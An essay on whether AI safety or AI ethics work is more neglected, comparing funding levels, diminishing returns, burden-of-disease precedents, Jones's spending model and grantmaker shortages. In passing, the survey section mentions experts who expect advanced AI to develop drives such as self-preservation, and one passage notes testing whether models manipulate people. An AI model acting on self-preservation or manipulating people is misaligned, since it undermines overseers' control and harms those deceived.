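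Both kinds of AI work include projects with known minimum costs. A lawsuit over a discriminatory hiring system needs enough money to reach a judgment, and some safety experiments need a large amount of computing power. These minimums may matter less for whole fields. 80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across problem areas, where they probably occur only at a very small scale, if at all. Funders have promised or given at least $100 million a year to each field, so neither field as a whole is that small, though a new specialty within either could be.

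### Research that makes later spending more effective

A field may need a good deal of groundwork before anyone can find or use its best opportunities. *Against neglectedness* argues that this could make work in a field more valuable as the field grows, and that even in well-funded fields people are often very unsure which methods work best. In the earlier example of faulty benefits software, auditors could protect people cheaply because they already knew which faults to fix. An equally harmful system that nobody had studied would have a smaller budget, but each dollar spent on repairing it would, for the moment, achieve less.

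Early research deserves credit for what it makes possible. Suppose a $1 million study makes the next $50 million of repairs 10% more effective. The study then does as much good as another $5 million of repairs would have done without it. This is a strong reason to fund research on a neglected problem, though it does little to justify funding repairs there before the research is done.

The reply also depends on whether the later money arrives and whether the people who spend it use the findings. 80,000 Hours advises donors to consider where resources are heading as well as where they are today. Rapid growth in a field affects different projects in opposite ways. If funding for catastrophic risks grows as much as Manifund forecasts, an ordinary project that goes unfunded this year may well find another donor next year. But a study that shows funders which projects work would become more valuable,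 because it would guide more spending.

### What other funders already know

Diminishing returns alone do not make a low budget a good sign, because other funders do not choose at random. Suppose every other donor shares your values, understands the problems as well as you do and wants to do the most good. They will move money into any field with a higher marginal return until the advantage disappears.

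In the twentyfold example with logarithmic returns, if k were 0.01 in the small field and 0.2 in the large one, such donors would have no reason to move money between budgets of $5 million and $100 million. The next $100,000 would protect 200 people in either field. The small field would have less funding because money achieves less there at any given budget. An outsider who saw only the budgets would wrongly expect the small field's next dollar to do 20 times as much good as the large field's. A field with no funding would look even more attractive to that outsider, although the informed donors had avoided it because its first dollar would do less good than a dollar spent elsewhere.

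In practice, other funders know some things that a newcomer doesn't, so weaker versions of this objection still apply. Another commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* investigated adaptation to extreme heat and could not find any organisations working on it, so the problem was highly neglected but donors had nowhere to send money.

However, much spending does not come from people trying to do the most good. *Against neglectedness* reports that only four charities on a list of 76 British animal charities appeared to focus on factory farming, which it considers by far the most important current problem in the area. If donors choose for other reasons, such as habit or affection for particular animals, a low budget is little evidence of what money could achieve. A discussion beneath the essay adds that returns would still diminish if people picked projects at random,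 since some would pick the best ones by luck.

The return on the next dollar also depends on the values used to judge it. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that people who care about a problem several times more than average should expect to do several times as much good, by their own standards, by working on it, because the rest of the world will have left more of the opportunities they value. This helps explain why people in both AI communities can believe that their own field offers unusually high returns. Each may be right by its own standards, and a comparison of budgets cannot show whose standards are better.

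A claim of neglect therefore needs an explanation of why funders have stayed away, as the example of ageing research showed. *Neglectedness is not enough* adds that newcomers should also use this explanation to decide what kind of work to do.

Coefficient's grants dominate the 2025 total for AI risks, so any explanation of why some work received less has to account for Coefficient's choices. A donor who trusts its research and shares its values has some reason to think it passed over work on present harms because the returns were lower. A donor who rejects its values can learn much less from those choices.

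Other funders may also react to a gift after someone makes it. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, analyse the good done by a donated dollar as a product of three terms:

- the change in good done for each change in the charity's activity;
- the change in activity for each change in its budget;
- the change in its budget for each change in the individual's donation.

If any of the three terms is zero, the donation does no good, however large the other two are. Budolfson and Spears are especially concerned about the last term. For example, suppose a large foundation always tops up a laboratory's budget to $10 million. When a small donor gives $50,000, the foundation gives $50,000 less, and the laboratory can do no more than before.

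But the foundation still has the $50,000 it saved and may spend it on something else. If it does, the small donor has in effect funded the foundation's next-best project, which could be nearly as good or much worse. A low funding share for a whole field cannot show which projects another funder would otherwise pay for.

### Narrow projects and broad labels

The formula assumes that r, p(r) and I all describe the same problem. That assumption is easiest to meet for a narrow intervention, such as repairing one country's benefits software. The budget is known, "solved" means that the software no longer wrongly cuts off anyone's payments, and auditors can estimate how many people the next repair would protect.

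It is much harder to say what p(r) would be for "AI ethics", because someone would have to decide how much each of its aims, such as fairer hiring software, safer chatbots for children and better working conditions for data labellers, contributes to solving a single problem. "AI safety" has the same difficulty, because it covers practical tools for testing today's models and theories about systems that do not exist yet. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation, and a broad label can include several of these as well as problems that researchers know how to solve.

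A broad label can also cover problems with very different levels of funding. Suppose a field receives $100 million, of which $95 million goes to one problem and $5 million to another of equal scale, and both have logarithmic returns with the same k. The next dollar is 19 times as valuable on the second problem, but the field's total does not show this. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, an essay critical of the framework, makes the general point in its title. The return on the next dollar for "AI safety" or "AI ethics" depends on which project receives it.

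Dividing a field into smaller parts does not by itself create better opportunities. Suppose a problem receives $100 million and has a million victims. If it is split into ten equal parts, each part receives $10 million and looks ten times as neglected. But each part also has only 100,000 victims, so scale multiplied by neglectedness stays the same. An analyst who uses one part's funding but counts all million victims will overstate the return tenfold.

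A donor choosing between specific projects is often better off estimating I·p′(r) directly. A short post in the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* section argues that neglectedness may be useful for scanning thousands of possible causes, but is only a clue to tractability, and that people should look directly at what more resources would achieve now. For the benefits software, this would mean asking which faults remain, how many people each one harms and what it costs to fix, and an auditor with good answers would have little need to know how much had already been spent.

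## How can spending be compared with the size of each problem?

People often compare each budget with the size of the problem because nobody can yet estimate what work on present harms or catastrophic risks as a whole would achieve. An auditor may be able to make such an estimate for one repair to benefits software.

The usual method is to divide spending by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be. A problem that kills 1,000 people every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000. If each receives $10 million a year, both get $10,000 per expected death, and neither is neglected relative to the other. This method improves on a funding share, which ignores the size of the problems. Researchers have made similar comparisons for medical research since the 1990s, with much better data than anyone has for AI.

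### The precedent in medical research

In the mid-1990s, the US Congress and the public worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, was not matching its spending to the harm that diseases cause. In a 1999 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe tested this by comparing NIH funding for 29 conditions with each condition's new cases, existing cases, deaths, years of life lost and disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is the equivalent of one healthy year lost to early death or disability.

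The number of cases did not predict a disease's funding, and deaths predicted it only weakly. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) were the best predictor, but they explained just 39% of the variation. AIDS and breast cancer looked well funded relative to deaths, years of life lost and DALYs, but for some other diseases the result depended on the measure.

Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the study with 2006 funding and found that DALYs explained 33% of the variation. A condition with twice the burden of another received only about 37% more money. Dividing their funding figures by their estimates of deaths and DALYs shows how much the choice of measure matters:

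| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | Funding per death | Funding per healthy year lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | $150m | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| AIDS | $2,902m | $207,000 | $5,000 |
| Injuries | $355m | $2,000 | $79 |
| Depression | $335m | $335,000 | $73 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67m | $500 | $41 |

Of these five conditions, depression receives the most money per death, because few deaths in the data are attributed directly to it. But it causes more lost healthy years than any other condition in the study, and it receives very little money per healthy year lost.

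Tuberculosis looked underfunded beside cancer when the comparison used deaths worldwide, but in this table it receives the most funding per healthy year lost. The table counts only North Americans, few of whom have the disease. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, notes that tuberculosis causes 0.08% of the DALYs in rich countries but nearly 2% of the world's. Whether its funding looks generous depends on whose health an American agency ought to count. Catastrophic risks raise a similar question about whether to count future people.

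A problem's funding can also look more generous because the problem has shrunk. Conditions around birth went from underfunded in 1996 to overfunded in 2006, which Gillum and colleagues attribute mainly to a 55% fall in their burden.

Later work suggests that disease funding follows past funding more closely than it follows disease burden. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) studied 46 diseases and found that burden explained 29% of the variation in 2019 funding, while 2008 funding explained 88%. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found that no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019, even with HIV/AIDS excluded as an outlier. It compared plain percentages, whereas the earlier studies used logarithms, which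 probably accounts for part of the difference. By contrast, *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* (Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl, 2013) found that funding was strongly related to deaths and hospital admissions.

A poor match between AI budgets and AI harms would therefore not be surprising. The medical literature also raises the question of whether a close match would be desirable.

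### Why equal spending per unit of harm can be wasteful

Lichtenberg (2001), in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*, uses a simple model of two equally severe diseases with N₁ and N₂ patients. Spending X on a disease gives a probability of finding a cure proportional to X^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. To cure as many people as possible with a fixed budget, a funder should set

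X₁/X₂ = (N₁/N₂)^(1/(1−α))

Finding a cure costs the same however many people have the disease, but the cure helps more people if the disease is common, so equal spending per patient is inefficient. If α is 0.5, a disease with twice as many patients should receive four times as much money.

In this example, the best way to divide $100 million is to spend $80 million on the more common disease and $20 million on the rarer one. Dividing the money in proportion to patients cures only about 1% fewer people. Differences in what research can achieve matter much more. If a given sum were ten times as likely to produce a cure when spent on the rarer disease as on the more common one, the rarer disease should receive about 96% of the money, and the proportional division would cure about 27% fewer people than the best one.

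Dividing the spending on each problem by its harm corrects for scale, but the comparison still assumes that returns to spending are logarithmic and that the problems are equally tractable. If both assumptions hold, the best policy is to spend in proportion to harm.

Millum points out that few critics of the NIH want exactly proportional funding, since a breakthrough may be more likely for one disease than for another. He asks whether proportional funding would be fair if those chances were equal. In one of his examples, 75 patients each stand to lose 40 healthy years to disease A, and 25 patients each stand to lose 20 to disease B. A funder has $12 million, and each $1 million spent on a disease saves every patient with it one healthy year.

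Proportional funding gives disease A $10.3 million and leaves a total burden of 2,685 years. Giving disease A everything leaves 2,600 years and does more for the patients who are worst off. Millum concludes that funding should follow burden but favour diseases that are worse for each patient. He also says funders should consider the burden expected when their research takes effect, which may be many years away. For AI, this means comparing today's grants with the harms of the systems people will be using when the research is finished.

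### The comparison with climate change

Some advocates compare funding for AI risks with funding for another large danger. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that the field is "underfunded relative to the scale of the risks". It estimates that philanthropic funding to limit climate change was about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times as much as AI safety and security received in 2024.

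The ratio implies that AI safety received $450–750 million, which is consistent with Manifund's total of $566 million for 2025. But the comparison uses different years. According to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), climate giving was $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024, so the ratio for that year was closer to 25.

The ratio of climate giving to AI safety funding has since fallen a long way. If AI safety receives the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026 and climate giving stays at its 2024 level, climate work will receive about six to ten times as much. Climate giving may have grown a little since 2024. In the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Mountford, who leads ClimateWorks, says early evidence suggests it held steady or increased in 2025.

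The climate range also includes estimates of what individuals give. Foundations alone gave $6 billion in 2024, about three times the AI forecast. Manifund's list is mostly organised grantmakers, but individuals supply much of their money, so either climate figure could be the fairer comparison.

None of these ratios shows that AI safety is underfunded, because there is no reason to think the two causes should receive equal amounts. If climate change were expected to do 20 times as much harm as AI, spending 20 times as much on it would give both causes the same amount per unit of harm. If AI were expected to do more harm than climate change, AI safety would receive less per unit of harm even if the budgets were equal. Supporting Coefficient's claim requires an estimate of the scale of each risk, but the ratios compare only budgets.

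### How much spending could the risk justify?

An economic model can estimate how much spending a risk would justify by itself, without comparing it with other causes. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this with the methods governments use for safety rules. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US yearly output per person, about $85,000.

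How much to spend also depends on what the money buys. In Jones's model, people choose between consuming their income now and spending part of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point,

s/(1−s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With values Jones considers cautious, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income on safety.

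The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending grows. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the other part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
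|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people also count, to a modest degree | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the ideal budget, as the 80% row shows, because less money is needed to solve most of the problem.

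The best budget can also be zero. Jones roughly estimates the value of the safety that the first dollar buys by multiplying the value of the removable risk by the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, that dollar buys about $3 worth of safety, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy about 30 cents' worth, and the best budget would be zero.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%. None of the runs gave any weight to future generations.

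One per cent of GDP is about $850 a year for each American. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is forecast at less than $6 per American. Companies and governments spend money on safety too, but if Jones's assumptions are anywhere near right, including that spending would probably not close the gap.

The model's least certain assumption is how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Nobody has measured this, and Jones tries almost the whole range of possible values. The model can therefore show that large budgets would be justified if spending reduces risk reasonably well, but not whether the projects now being considered for grants would reduce it that well. The model also leaves out present harms, and a similar calculation might justify spending much more on them too.

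### How the ranking reverses

Jones's 1% is lower than many researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Individual estimates vary much more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

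Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship, so the percentages may not represent the whole profession. The least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Field suggests better explanations of those ideas would help, though people who already worry about the risk are more likely to study it.

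Disagreement on this scale can reverse a comparison of spending with harm. Suppose present harms are as bad as 100,000 deaths a year, a number invented for illustration. The Humanity AI foundations' pledge of $100 million a year then comes to $1,000 per life. The table below gives the equivalent figure for catastrophic risks, using the $566 million for 2025. For simplicity, it counts only extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people, and spreads the risk evenly over ten years.

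| Chance of extinction within ten years | Future people count for nothing | Future people count 9 times as much as everyone now alive | Future people count 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $71,000 | $7,100 | $710 |
| 0.01% | $7,100 | $710 | $71 |
| 0.1% | $710 | $71 | $7 |
| 1% | $71 | $7 | $0.71 |

Present harms receive less money for their size, and so are more neglected, where the figure is above $1,000, while catastrophic risks are more neglected where it is below $1,000. With a 0.01% chance of extinction and no weight on future people, present harms are more neglected. Either a tenfold higher probability or a modest weight on future people reverses the ranking, even though catastrophic risks have the same 85% funding share in every cell.

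Better accounts of spending would matter only for figures near the $1,000 boundary. For example, using the 2026 forecast for catastrophic risks would roughly triple every figure in the table. The three cells at $710 would rise above $1,000, and the other nine would stay on the same side of it.

How much weight to give future people depends on ethics as well as prediction. The last column is equivalent to counting about 800 billion future people equally with those alive today. Jones notes that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasise that there could be trillions. Someone who thinks that nobody is harmed by never being born would use the first column, and so might someone who doubts that anyone can predict how today's grants will affect the distant future. Jones's own allowance for future generations only triples the value at stake, which is a much smaller increase than in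 either of the other columns.

Dividing spending by expected harm thus moves the dispute from budgets to probabilities and values. Surveys that ask for a general ranking do not settle that dispute. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 US voters to rate 18 risks. Both groups judged existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. The ranking depends on whether the greater damage outweighs the lower likelihood, which these ratings do not show.

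### Putting a number on present harms

The 100,000 deaths in the example are as open to dispute as the probabilities. Investigators have documented many present harms, but their findings do not provide a total. The study of the health-care algorithm showed that one system treated Black patients unfairly, but it could not show how many unexamined systems had similar faults. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and some victims of fraud never report it.

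Counts of AI harms can also be too high, because they may include harm that would have happened anyway. If a biased program replaced an equally biased manager, the program may have caused little additional harm. Similarly, criminals committed fraud long before they had AI. To correct for this, an analyst would have to estimate what would have happened without the technology.

Even a complete list of harms would mix lost wages, wrongful arrests, humiliation and deaths. Counting only deaths would make present harms look small, as it does with depression. Counting only money would make an unfair loan refusal look trivial if the applicant soon found another lender at the same rate. Health researchers widely use the DALY as a common unit, but AI harms have no equivalent. The $10 million value of a life comes from trade-offs people make between money and small risks of death, and no comparable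 standard figure exists for being refused a job because of one's race.

Many people would reject such a figure in principle. If people have a right not to suffer discrimination, violating that right is wrong even when the victim loses no money, and a large enough benefit to others does not automatically justify it. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as Millum recommends for disease, captures only part of this objection. Doubling the weight on harms to disadvantaged people would at most double the total for present harms, a small change compared with the differences in the table. Someone who treats protection from discrimination as a duty may refuse to weigh it against a probability of extinction at all.

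If people who accept the trade put the chance of extinction over the decade at 1% and give no weight to future people, present harms would have to be as bad as about 1.4 million deaths a year before they received less money for their size than extinction risk does. With a 0.01% chance, about 14,000 deaths a year would be enough.

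## What can an extra dollar buy in each field now?

A donor with $1 million to give this month can ask what the money would pay for without first settling the probability of extinction. Some organisations would hire researchers with it immediately, while others would have to leave it in the bank.

Room for more funding is the amount an organisation or field could still spend while meeting a funder's minimum standard for good done per dollar. Suppose a research group has a $2 million project that would do 10 units of good per dollar and a $5 million project that would do 3. A funder who requires at least 5 units per dollar sees room for $2 million, while one who accepts 2 sees room for $7 million. The two funders may disagree about whether the group is fully funded even though they agree about how much good each project would do.

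Room for more funding also depends on things that money buys only slowly. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes how GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is preparing for large gifts from people who have grown rich from AI. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so the charity has raised investment to expand its supply. Work on AI risks is more often short of people. It needs founders to start organisations, staff to run them, and grantmakers to decide which ones deserve money. If any of these people are missing, money can go unspent while plenty of useful work remains.

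### Money that waits for grantmakers

The best evidence of such a shortage comes from Coefficient Giving. Its grants for technical safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post by a team member, says that the team's staff tripled over a year, its grants roughly tripled too, and impact per dollar "stayed about the same". The team judged that it had funded about three times as much of both the very best work and work near its minimum standard.

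If returns were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, a 3.5-fold increase in a field's funding would have cut the value of the next dollar to about 29% of its earlier level. The team's experience suggests that in 2024 good grants were available but it had too little time to find them. In the post's main example, the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing time for one experiment. The grantmaker encouraged Gross to think bigger. After several conversations, the grantmaker gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to found a project on formal software verification, which means mathematically proving that programs behave as they should.

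Opportunities may have improved between 2024 and 2025, so returns may still diminish within any one year. Coefficient Giving reports that progress in AI has given safety researchers better tools and brought many more qualified people into the field. The evidence is also only a funder's opinion of its own grants. The funder's team had three grant investigators in late 2025, and many of the projects they had chosen were too new to have produced results.

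By May 2026 Coefficient was still short of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of its grantmakers, predicts that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the post says, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient had already extended the application deadline because too few people applied.

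Employers have an obvious reason to stress in job advertisements how much a recruit would matter, but outsiders can check part of Coefficient's claim by counting grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, puts the worldwide number at 30 to 60. If they distribute the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each will handle $31 million to $62 million on average. The profession has had little time to grow, since donors gave only about $9 million to the whole field in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

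Some grants also take much more work than others. Coefficient can answer applications and renew old grants fairly quickly. It increasingly wants to create new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar because staff must identify a gap, search for a founder and help that person to start. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this work. Its wish list includes a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

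Founders are scarce too. According to a footnote in the recruitment post, grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer, and many of Coefficient's successes came from looking beyond its own contacts. If so, the shortage of grantmakers also contributes to the shortage of founders.

### Why good organisations still have gaps

Scott Alexander, a blogger and occasional temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the money had to wait. In a comment on the recruitment post, Alexander named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research and METR, which study or test AI models; MATS, which trains safety researchers; and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. The list was a quick illustration, without a detailed case for each organisation.

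Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two who move millions of dollars to groups that simply seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that otherwise the fund is doing harm and should stop.

The post's author replied that a group can perform well, and be able to use more money, yet still have a gap for any of four reasons. Each would mean something different for an outside donor:

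| Why the gap exists | What another donor's dollar would probably do |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider mix of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer | Pay for work that Coefficient's money cannot |
| The extra work would do good, but too little to meet Coefficient's standard | Do less good than Coefficient's own next grant, if Coefficient is right |
| The group has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient has no time to check again | Fund good work now, some of which Coefficient might have funded later |
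| The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Bring forward work that Coefficient might have funded anyway |

The author added that some gaps may no longer exist, because news of a large grant can take time to spread. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

The author replied that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmakers mostly respond to applications, whereas Coefficient's new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and on creating organisations. That is a fair reason for Coefficient to need experienced people, but a weaker one for delaying money to established groups, which could receive quick grants in the meantime.

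Outsiders usually can't tell which of the four reasons applies. To them, a group that Coefficient considers excellent but hasn't had time to review looks the same as one it has reviewed and judged below its standard. As a low-effort remedy, one commenter proposed that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applies to each applicant.

Funding gaps can also appear inside well-funded organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the research charity's plans to use its new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team and support at least 20 fellows a year. Yet Founders Pledge, which advises donors, also recommends $500,000 for FAR.AI's Integrity Team, which tests whether AI models will manipulate people. The earlier $30 million may already be committed to other work, so this team could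 still be short of money.

### Two to five times the value

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In October 2025, Coefficient said it could typically offer other donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gave reasons for this estimate but published no calculation.

Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, including some work by conservative policy groups. Other groups need donors who suit their political setting. A European policy organisation, for example, has more influence if some of its money visibly comes from Europe. A dominant funder also misses some opportunities. Coefficient admits that it was slow to increase its technical safety grants, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting such work.

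Many groups also limit how much of their budget can come from one funder. A dollar from someone else then lets Good Ventures add about a dollar of its own. The effect of the gift depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with its dollar, so the added dollar doesn't necessarily double the gift's value.

Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a policy group that does 2 units per dollar will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. An outside donor's dollar then brings in a second dollar from Good Ventures, and together they do 4 units of good. Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside donor has added 3 units. If the group did only 1 unit per dollar, the donor would have added 2 − 1 = 1 unit, the same as without the match. But if Good Ventures' dollar would have sat in an account because nobody had time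 to grant it, moving it gives up very little good, so the shortage of grantmakers makes such matches more valuable.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes formal pledges to match outside donations at rates such as 0.5:1, 1:1 or 3:1, partly to give recipients a wider range of funders.

Coefficient knows the applicants far better than most outsiders, but it also wants more donors to take its advice, and nobody outside the organisation can check the multiplier. Even if the figure is right, it compares selected opportunities in AI safety with one foundation's marginal grant in the same field. It does not show that the field as a whole offers 2 to 5 times as much as work on present harms. The figure also predates the large increase in funding forecast for 2026. If the opportunities were so good because other donors were scarce, each new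 donor will leave slightly worse opportunities for the next.

### Research charities and political advocacy

In the United States, tax law affects how easily organisations raise money. An ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns, but donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction, and most private foundations and company matching schemes cannot give it much. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 forum post, argues that individuals should therefore switch their donations from research to political advocacy.

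The post compares FAR.AI's $30 million and a grant of nearly $40 million to MATS with the $310,000 that the largest 501(c)(4) in AI safety spent on lobbying in 2025. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying that year. These figures measure different things. The research grants may cover several years, while the $310,000 covers one group for one year. The industry total probably includes much lobbying that has little to do with safety.

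Giving to an advocacy group also costs the donor more than giving the same amount to a charity, because only the charitable gift is tax-deductible. In the post's example, someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity and saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give an advocacy group only $658,750. Each dollar to the advocacy group would therefore have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar to the charity to make switching worthwhile. The difference can disappear for smaller gifts, because since 2026 donors have not been able to deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. For example, a $15,000 gift from someone who earns $3 million costs the same either way.

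The post argues that lobbying easily passes this test, because companies can ignore safety research unless the law makes them use it. It does not estimate how much another dollar of lobbying would change the law. In the comments, its author calls the high value of direct lobbying an intuition and asks for more analysis.

One commenter objects that tax status matters less than the kind of work. This commenter says advocacy groups such as Palisade and PauseAI are ordinary charities and still struggle for money because most large funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk. Another points out that the post missed several of Coefficient's 2025 policy grants. The post's author replies that these all went to ordinary charities, which can do little lobbying.

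Even in a field that is short of money, a group may have enough or be unable to take a small gift. ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers about extinction risk, was accepting only donations of $100,000 or more. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, the donor adviser Zach Stein-Perlman recommended two advocacy groups in October 2025, although one of them already had money for most of 2026. Some gifts to politicians and political action committees, which fund election campaigns, seemed to him five times as effective as gifts to the best advocacy groups. This is one adviser's judgement, and *Stop donating to AI safety research* repeats it without having checked it.

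The shortage has probably eased since then, at least for some kinds of advocacy. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about 130 times the $310,000 lobbying bill. Groups that want to stop the development of more powerful AI are much less likely to receive money from an AI company, so an extra dollar may still matter more to them.

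### Gifts expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The value of the promise has roughly tripled in a year:

| When | Basis of the estimate | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Company valued at $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| October 2026 | Price in the latest private funding round | $79.4 billion |
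| November 2026 | Price of $83 a share when the company listed, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |

The first estimate comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* and the second from Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the share sale and a private placement raised $119.5 billion, but that money is for the company to spend and is separate from the pledges.

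The founders can still change their minds. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing for the listing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. After that, they need not delay giving for fear of losing control of the company. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of a stake and still help direct the founders' controlling vote.

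Employees may give sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches donated shares, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The money may then go into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold a donor's money until the donor recommends a charity. These funds have no annual payout requirement. Most cannot give much to 501(c)(4) groups, so the money is more likely to reach research charities than lobbyists.

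Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has not said when the fund will start giving.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. If the founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and spent a tenth of it on AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as Manifund's listed funders gave in 2025. But many people who work in AI also care about global poverty and animal welfare, and the founders may choose those causes instead. The company's announced gifts so far include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area and $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI.

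Future funding can affect what a donor should do today, even if it is uncertain. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, reasons that a dollar is worth more to a field this year if a great deal of money will reach it next year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that funding triples next year, and returns are logarithmic. A dollar given next year would then do a third as much good as one given today if the money arrives, and the same amount if it doesn't. On average it would do two-thirds as much good, so the donor should give now.

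The new money will lower returns less if a shortage of grantmakers delays spending, so it makes sense to train grantmakers and find founders before the money arrives. But an organisation that hires staff because it has been promised money takes a risk. Some charities did this with grants promised by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and suffered when it collapsed in 2022. Anthropic has real products and revenue, but its share price could still fall or its founders could lose interest.

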